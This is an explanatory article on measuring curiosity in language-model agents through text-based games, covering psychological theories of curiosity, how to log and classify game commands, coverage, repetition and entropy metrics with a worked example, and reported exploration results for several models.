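# Measuring curiosity in language-model agents through their behaviour in text-based games

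## What curiosity means and what a text game shows of it

A text-based game is a computer game played entirely in written language. The program describes a place, the player types a short command such as "go north", and the program prints what happened. People have played these games since the 1970s. Researchers now also use them to test how language models handle a long series of actions, whereas most tests pose a single question. Each run leaves a log of every command and reply, so researchers can trace where the model went and which objects it did or did not examine. These logs seem useful for studying whether a model is curious, much as psychologists have studied curiosity in rats and small children.

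A log records an agent's actions, but curiosity concerns the reasons for them. Suppose two agents play the same game and visit the same ten rooms. The first was told to look around the whole house. The second wasn't, and nothing in the ten rooms helps it towards its goal. The two logs could be identical, yet only the second run would be evidence of curiosity. Even then the evidence would be weak, since the second agent may have picked its doors at random.

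Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, describe the same problem in children and animals. A child who picks a risky door over a safe one may be curious or may like risk. A rhesus monkey will work at a colour-discrimination task for the chance to look out at its surroundings, but it may do so because it expects the view to be useful. Language models are easier to study than monkeys in this respect because researchers can read and change their instructions.

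Curiosity in the behavioural sense is a disposition to choose actions for the information they bring, beyond what the task or the instructions call for. Calling a program curious in this sense makes no claim about what, if anything, it experiences. Researchers cannot observe a disposition directly, so they count something else as a proxy, usually exploratory actions. Gómez Maureira (2023), in *Exploration through video games*, points out that a person can feel curious without exploring at all, so a low count is weaker evidence against curiosity than it may seem.

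### Two accounts from psychology

Daniel Berlyne, whose experiments from the 1950s onwards shaped the field, asked what triggers curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) summarises his answer as a group of triggers that includes novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity. Each produces conflict or uncertainty, which the animal or person seeks information to reduce. All four depend on a comparison with what the observer already knows. A kitchen that an agent enters for the first time is new to that run of the game, but hardly new to a model whose training text described many kitchens.

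Berlyne also sorted curiosity along two dimensions, which Kidd and Hayden illustrate with examples. The first separates perceptual curiosity, which drives an animal towards new sights and sounds and fades with exposure, from epistemic curiosity, which is a desire for knowledge and which Berlyne thought mainly human. The second runs from specific to diversive. Monkeys that work at a mechanical puzzle without a food reward show specific curiosity, a desire for a particular piece of information. Rats that prefer the unfamiliar parts of a maze, even with no task to do there, show diversive curiosity, a general appetite for stimulation. In a game, an agent that keeps returning to a locked chest resembles the monkeys, and one that wanders from room to room resembles the rats. The wandering may not count as curiosity, since Berlyne later reserved the term for the specific kind.

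On this account, interest should fade with repetition and peak at moderate complexity. Kidd and her collaborators found such a peak in infants of seven and eight months, who were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising. A game-playing agent with the same tendency would use more commands on an odd machine than on a plain chair, and would not spend long on a page of gibberish.

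*The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes curiosity as a kind of deprivation that arises when someone perceives a gap in their own knowledge. Gómez Maureira explains that the person therefore has to notice the gap and believe it can be closed. So a little knowledge should make people more curious than none. Kidd and Hayden report a trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues that is consistent with this prediction. People were least curious about a question when they had no idea of the answer or felt sure of it, and most curious when they had an idea but lacked confidence. They were also willing to pay to see an answer that they could have had for free after the session.

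A second experiment separates the effect of a knowledge gap from that of novelty. Smus describes it in *The Psychology of Curiosity*, a set of reading notes on Loewenstein's paper. Participants could uncover the cells of a grid of pictures. Each cell hid a different animal for some participants, while for others the cells together formed a single animal. The second group uncovered more cells. Neither group had seen what was under the covered cells, so novelty alone cannot explain the difference, but a partly uncovered animal leaves a very noticeable gap.

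Smus also lists five situations that provoke curiosity on Loewenstein's account. Writers of text games use four of them: a riddle, an unfinished story, an outcome that contradicts expectation, and a character who clearly knows something the player doesn't. The fifth, a fact once known and since forgotten, is harder to build into a game. Because curiosity is transient, the account also predicts that an agent will stop looking for an answer once it has found it.

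The two accounts can predict different behaviour in the same game. Suppose an agent has found half of a torn letter in the study and has not yet been in the cellar. Berlyne's perceptual curiosity would send it to the cellar, while an information gap would keep it in the study, searching for the other half. A count of rooms visited would register only the first choice. More often, the causes occur together. A humming locked box, for example, is new and surprising, and it also raises an obvious question. Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo, in *Quantifying Curiosity*, observe that people are curious about some unknown things and indifferent to others. They use a formal model of a learner to separate four possible causes that earlier research had typically confounded, including surprise and how much information a person can expect to gain.

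### Exploration, information-seeking, novelty preference and curiosity

Researchers often use these four words interchangeably, but they mean different things, and the first three can occur without curiosity causing them.

Exploration is any behaviour that brings an agent to places, objects or effects it has not yet met, whatever the reason for it. A program that chooses exits at random is exploring. So is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, when it searches a new patch locally for about fifteen minutes and then makes long directed movements, giving up immediate food for information about where food is. Kidd and Hayden note that three neurons could plausibly run this strategy, and that scientists do not usually call it curiosity.

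An information-seeking action is a command whose main effect is to reveal something, such as examine, read, search or ask. An agent that has to cook a meal and reads the recipe first is seeking instrumental information, which helps it reach its assigned goal. If it also reads the cook's personal letters, which have no bearing on the meal, that information is non-instrumental.

Novelty preference means choosing an unfamiliar option over a familiar one when the two are otherwise equal. In a study described by Kidd and Hayden, Wittmann and colleagues had people choose repeatedly among four images with different average payoffs. Some images were familiar and others new, but novelty was unrelated to payoff. People still favoured the new images, as though each carried a small extra value, called a novelty bonus.

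Curiosity can run against a preference for novelty. Schulz and Bonawitz showed children a red box with two levers that made two puppets pop up. With some children, the experimenter and child pressed both levers at once, so nobody could tell which lever moved which puppet. The experimenter then brought out a new yellow box and left the children alone for a minute. These children played mostly with the red box. They would have scored low on a measure of novelty preference, even though they were seeking the information they lacked.

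Kidd and Hayden prefer not to separate curiosity from the wider category. Because an observer often cannot tell inner motives from outer ones, they treat curiosity as a drive for information, whatever its origin. That definition is sensible for worms and infants. It is too broad for a language-model agent, because it would count the recipe-reader as curious, and because here the experimenter has written the goal and can say fairly precisely, though not perfectly, what the task requires. In an unfamiliar game almost any drawer might hold a key, so an agent that opens them all may, like the monkey at the window, be looking at something it takes to be useful.

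### How a text game works

An invented game might open by describing a boathouse with a rowing boat hanging from the beams, a workbench against the wall, and a door to the north. The player types "examine workbench" and learns that the bench has a drawer. Typing "open drawer" reveals a brass key and adds five points to the score. The game responds to "lift boathouse" by saying that this is impossible, and to "ponder boat" by saying that it does not recognise the word "ponder". An old diary lies under a tarpaulin in the boat. No description mentions the diary until the player looks in the boat, and reading it earns no points.

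A text game's parser turns a typed phrase into an action. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, a collection of text games for testing language models, explain that an error reply usually shows whether the parser understood a command that cannot be carried out or failed to understand it, so the player can still learn something from a failed command. Some parsers accept a phrase close to the expected one, while others require exact wording. An attempt to look under the tarpaulin might therefore succeed in one game and count as an error in another, even if the player's interest is the same.

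The diary is useful because the game awards points separately from its descriptions. Finding either the key or the diary gives the agent something new to read about, but only the key earns points. An agent that plays purely for points has no use for the diary once it knows that diaries earn nothing. Until then, opening the boat is a sensible way for it to look for points.

### The agent and its scaffold

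A language model takes in text and produces a continuation of it. To play a game, it needs a scaffold, a program that passes text between the model and the game and keeps a record of the run. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. At each step, the scaffold adds the game's latest reply to the record and sends the record to the model. The model produces a short phrase, which the scaffold passes to the game as a command. This repeats until the game ends or the step budget runs out.

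Cui and colleagues keep their prompt minimal. It states that the goal is to finish the game "with the highest score", asks for a single short phrase each turn, and suggests the command "help" for when the model is stuck. The model has a budget of 100 commands. This is a fair way to test ability, but it makes any exploration in the logs harder to attribute to curiosity, because an agent told to score points has a reason to open every drawer. Removing that reason would require [a different prompt](#).

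Other features of the scaffold matter as much as the prompt. If it drops older history to save space, the agent may re-enter rooms it no longer has a record of visiting, which looks like a preference for familiar places in the log. A measured rate of exploration therefore describes a model in a particular scaffold. Amayuelas and colleagues similarly treat the language model as one component of a larger system, alongside a part that predicts how the environment will respond, a lasting memory and a rule for choosing actions. Their standard for curiosity is stricter than the behavioural one. In their view, current agents only sample varied actions from a fixed model, and the word "curiosity" should be reserved for systems that choose actions in order to improve their predictions, an idea known as learning progress.

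### The main environments, and why they suit the question

Five environments recur in this research:

- TextWorld generates artificial games of varying complexity, and the ten cooking games that Cui and colleagues took from it need about 14 commands each on average.
- ALFWorld sets household chores and pays a single reward at the end, with little explanation when a command fails.
- ScienceWorld sets tasks from elementary-school science and often allows several routes, so that a player can heat something in the kitchen oven or in the workshop's blast furnace.
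- Jericho collects games that people wrote for other people to enjoy, among them the treasure hunt *Zork* and the horror story *Anchorhead*; some take 17 commands to finish and others more than 500.
- TALES puts all of these, together with a faster relative of TextWorld, behind one minimal scaffold, for 122 tasks in total.

Text games are practical for studying curiosity. The log is complete, and a researcher can replay it through the game to recover facts that the agent never saw. Cui and colleagues do this to find where the agent was at each step, what it carried and which rooms it had visited. The world is also easy to edit. A game's author can add or remove a worthless diary by changing a few lines, whereas Schulz and Bonawitz had to build boxes with levers. Because the descriptions and commands are in ordinary language, an agent doesn't need vision or motor skills, so poor performance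 is less likely to come from trouble with the controls.

A game's score is a poor measure of curiosity. TALES includes a game called Simon Says, in which the player repeats the commands it is given and has nothing to discover. Models' scores on it correlate at 0.79 with their scores on the whole suite. Much of the difference in total scores seems to come from how accurately models can follow a long record, which an agent could do without being curious.

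In an unfamiliar game, the early steps an agent takes to find out what is possible look just like wasted steps, even in a complete log. For this reason, Cui and colleagues built automatic detectors for repeating a command that has already failed and for acting on things that are not there, but not for poor strategy. Whether a step is exploratory or wasted depends on what the agent already knew, and some of that knowledge came from its training, which may have included a walkthrough of the same game.

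## Turning a game transcript into counts of exploratory actions

To count exploratory actions in a game transcript, a researcher has to decide what to store at each turn, how to sort the commands, and when two moments in a game count as the same. These decisions can change the counts considerably. For example, the same twelve commands can contain two repeated steps or seven, depending on what counts as a repeat.

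### What to record at each turn

For every turn, the log should hold the command, the game's full reply and the state of the game afterwards. The state is needed because a reply such as "Taken." leaves out which room the agent is in. Jericho's games store their world as a tree of objects, with each object placed under whatever contains it (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019, *Interactive Fiction Games*). The player and the items in a room are under that room, and the player's possessions are under the player. A logging program can read this tree after each command to record where the agent is and what is around it.

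Jericho can also save and restore a game, so a logging program can save, issue "look" and "inventory", store the replies and restore the game without affecting the agent's play. Hausknecht and colleagues did this to give some of their agents a fresh room description at every step. In a study of curiosity, the extra text should stay in the log. An agent that receives the room description every turn has no reason to type "look", so its count of inspections will drop however curious it is.

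It also helps to keep the model's raw output beside the command the game acted on. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026), which presents a method for making language-model agents vary their actions, points out that two differently worded outputs may be the same action. Counting "west", "w" and "go west" as three actions, when they are one command, makes an agent look more varied than it is.

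### A log of twelve commands

An example game has five rooms. A hall leads south to the kitchen, east to the study, north to the garden and west to a locked cellar. The game accepts six types of action (go, look, examine, read, take and open) and prints a room's full description whenever the player enters. The agent starts in the kitchen and has just seen its description.

| Step | Command | Result | Kind |
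|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look | the kitchen description again | inspection |
| 2 | examine table | a description of the table | inspection |
| 3 | north | enters the hall | movement, new room |
| 4 | east | enters the study | movement, new room |
| 5 | read letter | the text of the letter | inspection |
| 6 | west | back in the hall | movement |
| 7 | west | the cellar door is locked | failed movement |
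| 8 | examine door | a description of the door | inspection |
| 9 | north | enters the garden | movement, new room |
| 10 | south | back in the hall | movement |
| 11 | examine door | the same description of the door | inspection |
| 12 | east | back in the study | movement |

Most commands in a text game are movements, inspections or manipulations such as taking and unlocking, though this agent manipulates nothing. A command of any kind can also be invalid or a repeat. Step 11, for example, is a repeated inspection. It is therefore simpler to give each command one kind and to mark separately whether it worked and whether the agent had already tried it in the same situation.

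Some commands could be classified as either of two kinds. Opening a drawer is a manipulation, but its main effect may be to reveal what is inside. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts "go to", "open" and "examine" as information-gathering actions. That makes sense in ALFWorld, where an agent sees what a cupboard holds only by going to it or opening it. In the log above, the same rule would cover at least ten of the twelve commands and leave little to compare. Researchers should decide how to classify such commands before looking at any results.

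Hausknecht and colleagues call an action valid if the parser recognises it and it changes the state of the game. This definition suits an agent that is learning to win, but reading a letter usually changes nothing in the game, so keeping only valid actions would remove much of what a curious player does. When measuring curiosity, it is better to call a command invalid only if the parser cannot understand it or the game refuses it. Step 7 is invalid by this rule, although the agent learned from it that the cellar was locked.

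### When two moments count as the same

To say that an agent has been somewhere or tried something before, a researcher needs a rule for matching states. The obvious candidates are the text of the latest reply, the name of the room, and the internal state of the game engine, the program that runs the world. The choice changes the counts for the twelve-command log considerably:

| What counts as the state | Distinct states | Repeated state-action pairs |
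|---|---|---|
| Latest reply, word for word | 8 | 0 of 12 |
| Room name | 4 | 2 of 12 |
| Engine state, including a turn counter | 13 | 0 of 12 |
| Engine state, including marks for visited rooms but no turn counter | 7 | 0 of 12 |
| Only the positions and conditions of the player and objects | 4 | 2 of 12 |

A state-action pair is a command together with the state in which the agent issued it. If states are identified by room name, steps 11 and 12 repeat the pairs from steps 8 and 4, respectively. If they are identified by the game's latest reply, the agent never repeats a pair. For example, it examined the same door twice, but these count as different pairs because it did so once just after learning that the cellar was locked and once just after reading the hall's description.

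Reply text is the easiest thing to match because matching it requires no access to the game engine. Dupty and colleagues call a reply a duplicate if exactly the same text appeared earlier in the run. A run of L texts with D duplicates therefore contains L − D distinct texts. Here there are 13 texts, including the opening description, and 5 duplicates, which leaves 8 distinct texts. The rule works well in ALFWorld, which builds its replies from fixed templates.

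In other games, exact matching can count too many observations as new. Many games print a short description when the player returns to a room. If this game had printed only "Hall" and "Study" on later visits, the same path would have produced ten distinct texts. *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games* (2018) describes *Star Court*, a game that randomly varies the description of a job although its engine treats all the jobs as the same state. The generated games in *AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) show the time of day in every observation, so under exact matching an agent that stood still would appear to see something new at every step.

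Exact matching can also count too few actions as exploratory. ALFWorld answers every failed command with "Nothing happens." *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a run in which an agent tries and fails to examine a book it isn't holding, and later to pick up a laptop while holding the book. From these and later attempts, the agent correctly concludes that it can examine only what it holds and can carry only one object. A duplicate count would treat the second failure as a wasted step because it gets the same reply as the first. An agent can therefore learn from failed actions, although Dupty and colleagues argue that avoiding them loses no information because they leave the game's state unchanged.

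Room names avoid these problems and work well for measuring coverage, but they treat everything that happens in a room as one state. If the agent examined the cellar door, found a key in the garden and came back to examine the door again, a log that matched states by room name would record the second examination as a pointless repeat.

The engine's own state is often too exact to count directly. Jericho can reduce it to a hash, a number that shows whether two states are identical but, as *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) notes, not how they differ. If the engine counts turns, no two states ever match. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) explains that when every state is unique, every count is one, so the counts can't measure novelty. One remedy is to count selected features, such as the agent's position. *One Life to Learn* (2025), which deals with learning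 the rules of an unfamiliar world, similarly leaves out the state of the random-number generator when comparing states, and sorts the lists of objects so that two copies of the same world compare as equal.

People who build exploration algorithms face the same trade-off. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes a program that explores video games and keeps an archive of "cells", each a group of states treated as one. In *Pitfall*, the program soon stopped finding new rooms, probably because its cells lumped too many different states together. With finer cells it found more rooms, until the runs used up 50 gigabytes of memory. A version for text games, in *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (2020), groups similar replies but adds the current score to each cell, so the same kitchen at two scores can count as two places. *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (2020) uses a map of known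 facts about the world together with the game state.

A search algorithm can use whatever definition leads it to the goal. A reasonable default for measuring behaviour is the agent's location, what it carries and the condition of the objects (open, locked, lit), with clocks and visit marks removed. In the log above, this gives the same result as using room names, because the agent never moved or opened anything.

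### Coverage of rooms, objects and checkpoints

Room coverage is the number of rooms the agent has entered divided by the number of rooms in the game, here 4/5. The numerator is easy to count, but the denominator requires a complete map, which the log of a single run doesn't contain. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) obtained one for a set of classic adventure games by modifying their source code to list every room and the links between rooms.

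An agent can enter a room and learn almost nothing about it. La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026) therefore also measure object coverage in *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*, a test of models that steer a simulated robot by camera. Object coverage is the number of objects the agent saw clearly divided by the number it could have seen. A text game has no camera, so the researcher must choose what "saw" means. Suppose a game has five objects: a table, a letter, a cellar door, a flowerpot in the garden and a key under the flowerpot. The agent has acted on the first three without picking up or storing any of them. It then enters the garden, where the description mentions the flowerpot but not the key, and leaves at once. The agent has discovered 4 of 5 objects if a mention is enough, or 3 of 5 if it must also have acted on them. Zhang and colleagues count only objects that an agent has picked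 up or stored, so under their rule this agent scores zero.

Ye and colleagues combine several kinds of discovery in one number, Exploration Checkpoint Coverage (ECC):

ECC = checkpoints covered ÷ all checkpoints

A checkpoint is a location, an object or an affordance (something the agent can do with an object, such as opening it). A program lists the checkpoints from the engine's internal state, so no person or language model has to judge what is there. It then matches strings in the run to find which checkpoints the agent covered. The agent covers a location when it receives the room's description, an object when the object appears in a reply to an examination or other interaction, and an affordance when it successfully carries out the action.

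The example has five rooms, five objects and two affordances (reading the letter and unlocking the cellar). The agent has covered four rooms, three objects (the table, letter and door) and one affordance (reading the letter), so its ECC is 8/12. It has not covered the cellar room, the flowerpot, the key or the unlocking affordance. Counting the flowerpot as found just because it was mentioned would raise the score to 9/12.

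The list of checkpoints matters more than the formula. Ye and colleagues filter theirs by relevance, and in ALFWorld their object list consists of "task-relevant items and receptacles". This suits their purpose of training agents to explore first and complete tasks afterwards. In a study of curiosity, though, filtering by relevance removes some of the best evidence. The worthless diary in the boathouse might never make the list, so an agent that found and read it would get no credit. Keeping separate lists of task-relevant and irrelevant items, and reporting coverage of each, would fix this. Game testers face a similar choice when they measure what share of a predefined list of states or actions a test has reached, as *A Large Language Model-Based Framework for Automated Game Quest Testing* (2026) does.

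Some measures would penalise curiosity. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) divides the number of visited states that lie on at least one successful route by the number of all visited states. A high ratio means that little exploration was wasted, so an agent that took a detour to read a diary would lower its score.

### Rates of movement, inspection and repetition

Coverage depends on where an agent has been by the end of a run. Rates describe how it spent its steps.

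The share of moves into new rooms is successful moves that reach an unvisited room divided by all successful moves, which is 3/6 in the log. *MNIST-PRO* (2026), in which an agent sees an image only in small glimpses, reports the complementary revisit rate, which is returns to earlier positions divided by all movement actions. If the failed attempt to enter the cellar counts as a movement action, the revisit rate in the log is 3/7, and the two figures don't add up to one.

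The inspection rate is the number of inspections divided by the number of commands, here 5/12. The share of inspections that revealed something new is also worth reporting. Dupty and colleagues report this share for their broader class of information-gathering actions and call it the new-information rate. For inspections alone, it is 3/5 here, because the first "look" reprinted the opening text and the second look at the door produced nothing new.

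The repeated state-action rate is the number of steps whose state and command have occurred together earlier in the run, divided by all steps. If states are identified by room name, the rate here is 2/12. Dupty and colleagues also report a repetitive action rate, which uses a much looser rule: a step is repetitive if either the command or the reply has occurred before. Seven of the twelve steps meet that condition, including step 9, when the agent discovered the garden. Step 9 counts because the agent had already typed "north" in the kitchen. In games with compass directions, this rule would mark many real discoveries as repetition. ALFWorld mostly avoids the problem because its movement commands name their destination, as in "go to drawer 1".

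Variety of action has its own measure, a normalised entropy that Zhang and colleagues use:

action entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log N

Here pᵢ is the share of commands of type i, and N is the number of types available. The result is 0 if the agent always does the same kind of thing and 1 if it uses every type equally often. The log contains seven "go" commands, three "examine", one "look", one "read", and no "take" or "open". Using natural logarithms, the sum is 1.075 and log 6 is 1.792, so the entropy is 1.075 / 1.792 = 0.60.

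That figure depends heavily on how the researcher groups the commands. Treating north, south, east and west as separate types gives nine types instead of six and an entropy of 0.85. Zhang and colleagues calculate the score within a sliding window of recent commands, which shows changes over time but can limit the maximum score. A window of ten commands in a game with twenty action types cannot score above 0.77, because it can contain at most ten of those types. Scores from different games are comparable only if they are calculated with comparable action types and windows.

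### Stopping early

Many agents can end a run themselves, sometimes so early that rates calculated from it are meaningless. Ye and colleagues report an extreme case in which an agent told to explore a bedroom typed "done" as its first command and scored zero on checkpoint coverage.

La Malfa and colleagues define two measures for this. Steps used is the number of steps taken divided by the step budget, which they set at ten steps per room. Early stop is 1 if the agent ends the run with rooms still unvisited and at least three steps left in the budget, and 0 otherwise. With five rooms, the budget would be 50 steps. If the agent in the log chose to stop after step 12, it would score 0.24 for steps used and 1 for early stop, because it never entered the cellar and had 38 steps left. With a budget of only 12 steps, the same run would score 1 for steps used and 0 for early stop.

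The number of steps used is easiest to interpret alongside room coverage. When both are low, the agent gave up. When an agent uses most of its steps but covers few rooms, it wasted moves. If a room is locked, an agent that has tried the door and found no key may have good reason to stop. A fairer measure of early stopping would count only the rooms the agent could have reached with what it had found. Another option is to check that the key was within the agent's reach, as it was here.

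### What happens when the agent dithers

Suppose the agent doesn't stop. It goes west to the hall, examines the door, goes east to the study and reads the letter, then repeats the sequence twice. These twelve extra commands reveal nothing new.

| Measure | After 12 commands | After 24 commands |
|---|---|---|
| Room coverage | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Checkpoint coverage | 8/12 | 8/12 |
| Distinct replies | 8 | 8 |
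| Moves into new rooms | 3/6 | 3/12 |
| Inspection rate | 5/12 (0.42) | 11/24 (0.46) |
| Inspections that reveal new text | 3/5 | 3/11 |
| Repeated state-action pairs | 2/12 (0.17) | 14/24 (0.58) |
| Action entropy | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Steps used, from a budget of 50 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The inspection rate and the action entropy, the two measures a reader might most easily take for signs of curiosity, both rise slightly, which is the wrong direction. The coverage figures do not change, while the share of moves into new rooms and the share of inspections that reveal something both fall by half or more.

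Other kinds of aimless behaviour affect these measures differently. If the agent had spent twelve commands walking back and forth between the hall and the study, its inspection rate would have halved to 5/24 and its entropy would have dropped to 0.40. A high inspection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the new-information figure, and entropy is weak evidence of exploration unless we know what the varied actions achieved.

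### Counting novelty within one run and across runs

Counting how often an agent has seen something is an older idea than language-model agents. In *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games*, Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2018) trained small neural networks to find a coin at the end of a chain of rooms. To encourage exploration, they gave the networks a bonus reward for unfamiliar observations and compared two ways of calculating it.

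The cumulative bonus is β × n^(−1/3), where β sets the size of the bonus and n is the number of times the agent has seen the observation since training began, across all runs. With β at 1, the agent would receive 1 the first time it saw the hall in the log, 0.79 the second time, 0.69 the third and 0.22 the hundredth. The episodic bonus is β the first time an observation appears in a run and 0 after that. In the harder games, the episodic bonus helped the networks much more than the cumulative one did.

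A researcher can use these counts without giving the agent a bonus. For a language model that keeps no memory between runs, counting within each run is the natural choice, because nothing is familiar to the model from earlier runs. Pooling the counts across runs shows whether different runs explored the same places. If ten runs each reach four rooms, for example, the pooled count shows whether they were always the same four. The pooled count also becomes relevant to what is familiar to the agent if the scaffold carries notes from one run to the next.

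Yuan and colleagues count states rather than state-action pairs because most commands in a text game leave the agent in the same state. If they had rewarded every new pair, the network could have earned bonuses by typing one unrecognised command after another. Counting pairs causes the same problem in measurement, because an agent that types gibberish produces many new state-action pairs.

An agent can score highly even on a well-chosen novelty count by following a fixed routine. One of the trained networks did almost perfectly in unfamiliar mazes, but Yuan and colleagues found from its commands that it always tried the exits in anti-clockwise order, apart from backing out of dead ends. Maximising novelty can also lead an agent to pass up information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves that, in one small environment, an agent that maximises a count-based bonus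 over 64 steps or more will always skip the inspection available at the start.

### When the inspections happen

None of the rates above depends on when the agent makes each inspection, provided the result is the same, but the timing matters for interpretation. Examining the cellar door just after finding it locked looks like a response to a question that has come up, while examining it ten steps later for no apparent reason is harder to explain.

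Splitting the run is a simple way to see how the agent's actions change over time. In the first six commands of the log, the agent makes three inspections and its action entropy is 0.69. In the last six, it makes two inspections, both of the same door, and the entropy is 0.36. With many runs, a researcher can draw an action-frequency profile, which shows the share of runs in which the agent took each kind of action at each step.

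Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, drew such profiles for five models in a grid game presented as text. The agent had to collect three keys and leave through a door. It could see only nearby squares, but it could use energy to scan a wider area or measure squares whose contents were still undecided. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 3 models did most of their scanning and measuring in the earliest steps and then mainly moved. GPT-5 mini gathered far more information at the start than the other three. Qwen3 hardly scanned, and used its early steps and most of its energy to interact with whatever was in front of it. Averaging over the whole run would have hidden most of these patterns.

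A weakness of profiles by step number is that runs drop out as they end. GPT-5 mini's successful runs lasted between 23 and 42 steps on average, depending on grid size, so its profile at step 100 mostly describes runs that were going badly. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also aligned the runs by progress, looking at the ten steps after the agent first held zero, one, two or three keys. Scanning and measuring generally declined as the agent collected keys, and several models interacted much more right after the third key, when only the door remained.

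An agent that wanted information only for the sake of the keys would behave this way. The same alignment could test for curiosity if the milestone were the point at which information stops being useful. Reading the letter would be better evidence of curiosity if the agent had already finished its task, knew that reading it would earn no reward, and still had commands left. Many games end as soon as the player wins, so the researcher may have to change the game to keep it running.

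## How much current agents explore, and what to compare it with

Ye and colleagues tested how much agents explore when they have no other task. They placed five language models in three text environments: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft. In TextCraft, the player gathers materials and works out recipes for crafting items. The researchers prompted each agent to understand its surroundings "through systematic exploration". The agent had up to 100 steps per run and could stop earlier if it judged that it had explored enough.

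The table gives average checkpoint coverage (the share of listed items the agent found), with the average number of steps in brackets. The last two rows show models after further training on tasks.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8% (62) | 89.3% (98) | 82.5% (97) | 89.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.3% (25) | 38.7% (51) | 57.6% (31) | 49.3% |
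| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8% (23) | 33.7% (98) | 22.1% (66) | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5% (19) | 29.3% (88) | 20.6% (22) | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% (37) | 32.1% (63) | 15.2% (51) | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, task-trained | 32.8% (36) | 12.9% (43) | 10.8% (15) | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, task-trained | 11.2% (12) | 15.4% (7) | 11.3% (9) | 12.6% |

The step counts help explain the low scores. GPT-4.1 stopped in ALFWorld with three-quarters of its step budget left. Llama 3.1 8B used almost its whole budget in ScienceWorld but found only a third of the checkpoints, so its low score there came from wasted moves.

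Claude's 89.5% shows that a model from late 2025 could map a small text world thoroughly when asked. The prompt called the agent "curious" and told it to try different actions and paths, so the score is little evidence of what the model would do without such instructions. A low score is also ambiguous, since an agent that stops early may have no inclination to continue or may have misjudged how much was left to explore.

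### What training does to coverage

The task-trained models learned through GRPO, in which the model plays the same situation eight times and the training program makes the choices in runs with above-average reward for the group more likely. When the only reward was for completing tasks, average coverage fell by about ten percentage points in both models.

For Qwen2.5-7B, much of the fall came from stopping early. Its runs averaged 37 to 63 steps before training and 7 to 12 after. It found 15.4% of ScienceWorld's checkpoints in about seven steps, which is quick, although the first few discoveries are usually the easiest. In ALFWorld, by contrast, Qwen3-4B took nearly twice as many steps after training and covered slightly less.

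Ye and colleagues also trained models with a mixture of rewards. For every five practice runs that rewarded task success, one rewarded checkpoint coverage. The resulting agent covered 87% of the checkpoints in one ALFWorld bedroom.

The mixed training also changed how agents behaved on ordinary tasks, with no separate exploration phase. In failed runs, the rate of repeated actions was 63.4% for the task-only agent and 24.9% for the agent with mixed training. Information-seeking rose from 1.0% to 7.5%, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20.1%. These comparisons need some care because the agent with mixed training failed less often, so its failures probably came from harder tasks. Also, an agent that looks for information while a task is going wrong may well be looking for something that helps with the task.

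More coverage tended to produce more useful knowledge. Ye and colleagues gave each explorer's written summary to the same model, Qwen3-4B, before it attempted tasks. Compared with no summary, Claude's summaries raised Qwen's success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average and GPT-4.1's raised it by 2.0, while those from the smaller models lowered it slightly.

The experiment included neither a random player nor human players. We therefore can't tell whether Qwen2.5-7B's 22.2% is better than chance.

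### A grid world where many models do worse than chance

*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) includes a random player in its experiment. The model steers a robot around a map of 19 by 21 characters by choosing up, down, left or right. Question marks hide the map at first, and each move permanently reveals the five-by-five square of cells around the robot. The prompt asks the model to uncover as much as possible within 400 steps. The table shows the share of the map that some of the nine models uncovered without worked examples in the prompt.

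| Player | Easy map | Medium map | Hard map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.5% | 99.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 99.5% | 58.6% |
| **Random moves** | **53.7%** | **45.8%** | **35.6%** |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 42.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.7% | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.0% | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.9% | 16.1% | 16.0% |

Six of the nine models uncovered less of the easy and medium maps than the random player did, and five uncovered less of the hard one. Many of them favoured moving up and right, ended up in a corner with walls on both sides, and repeated the same moves for tens of steps, sometimes more than a hundred. A random player eventually wanders out of a corner. The models seem to have got stuck, so their low scores are not good evidence that they lacked interest in the unseen cells.

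Coverage depended heavily on the prompt. Adding five worked examples of moves raised QwQ-32B's coverage from 22.7% to 68.2% on the medium map but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 58.6% to 45.2% on the hard map.

### Why a game's score is a poor substitute

Scores are easier to find than coverage figures, but they can't replace them as a measure of exploration. Sandfuchs and colleagues also asked the models to reach a marked goal on the same grid-world maps. On the easy map, Gemma 3 27B reached the goal in every attempt, although it explored less than a random player. On the medium map, GPT-5 mini uncovered 99% of the cells when asked to explore but never reached the goal when asked to navigate.

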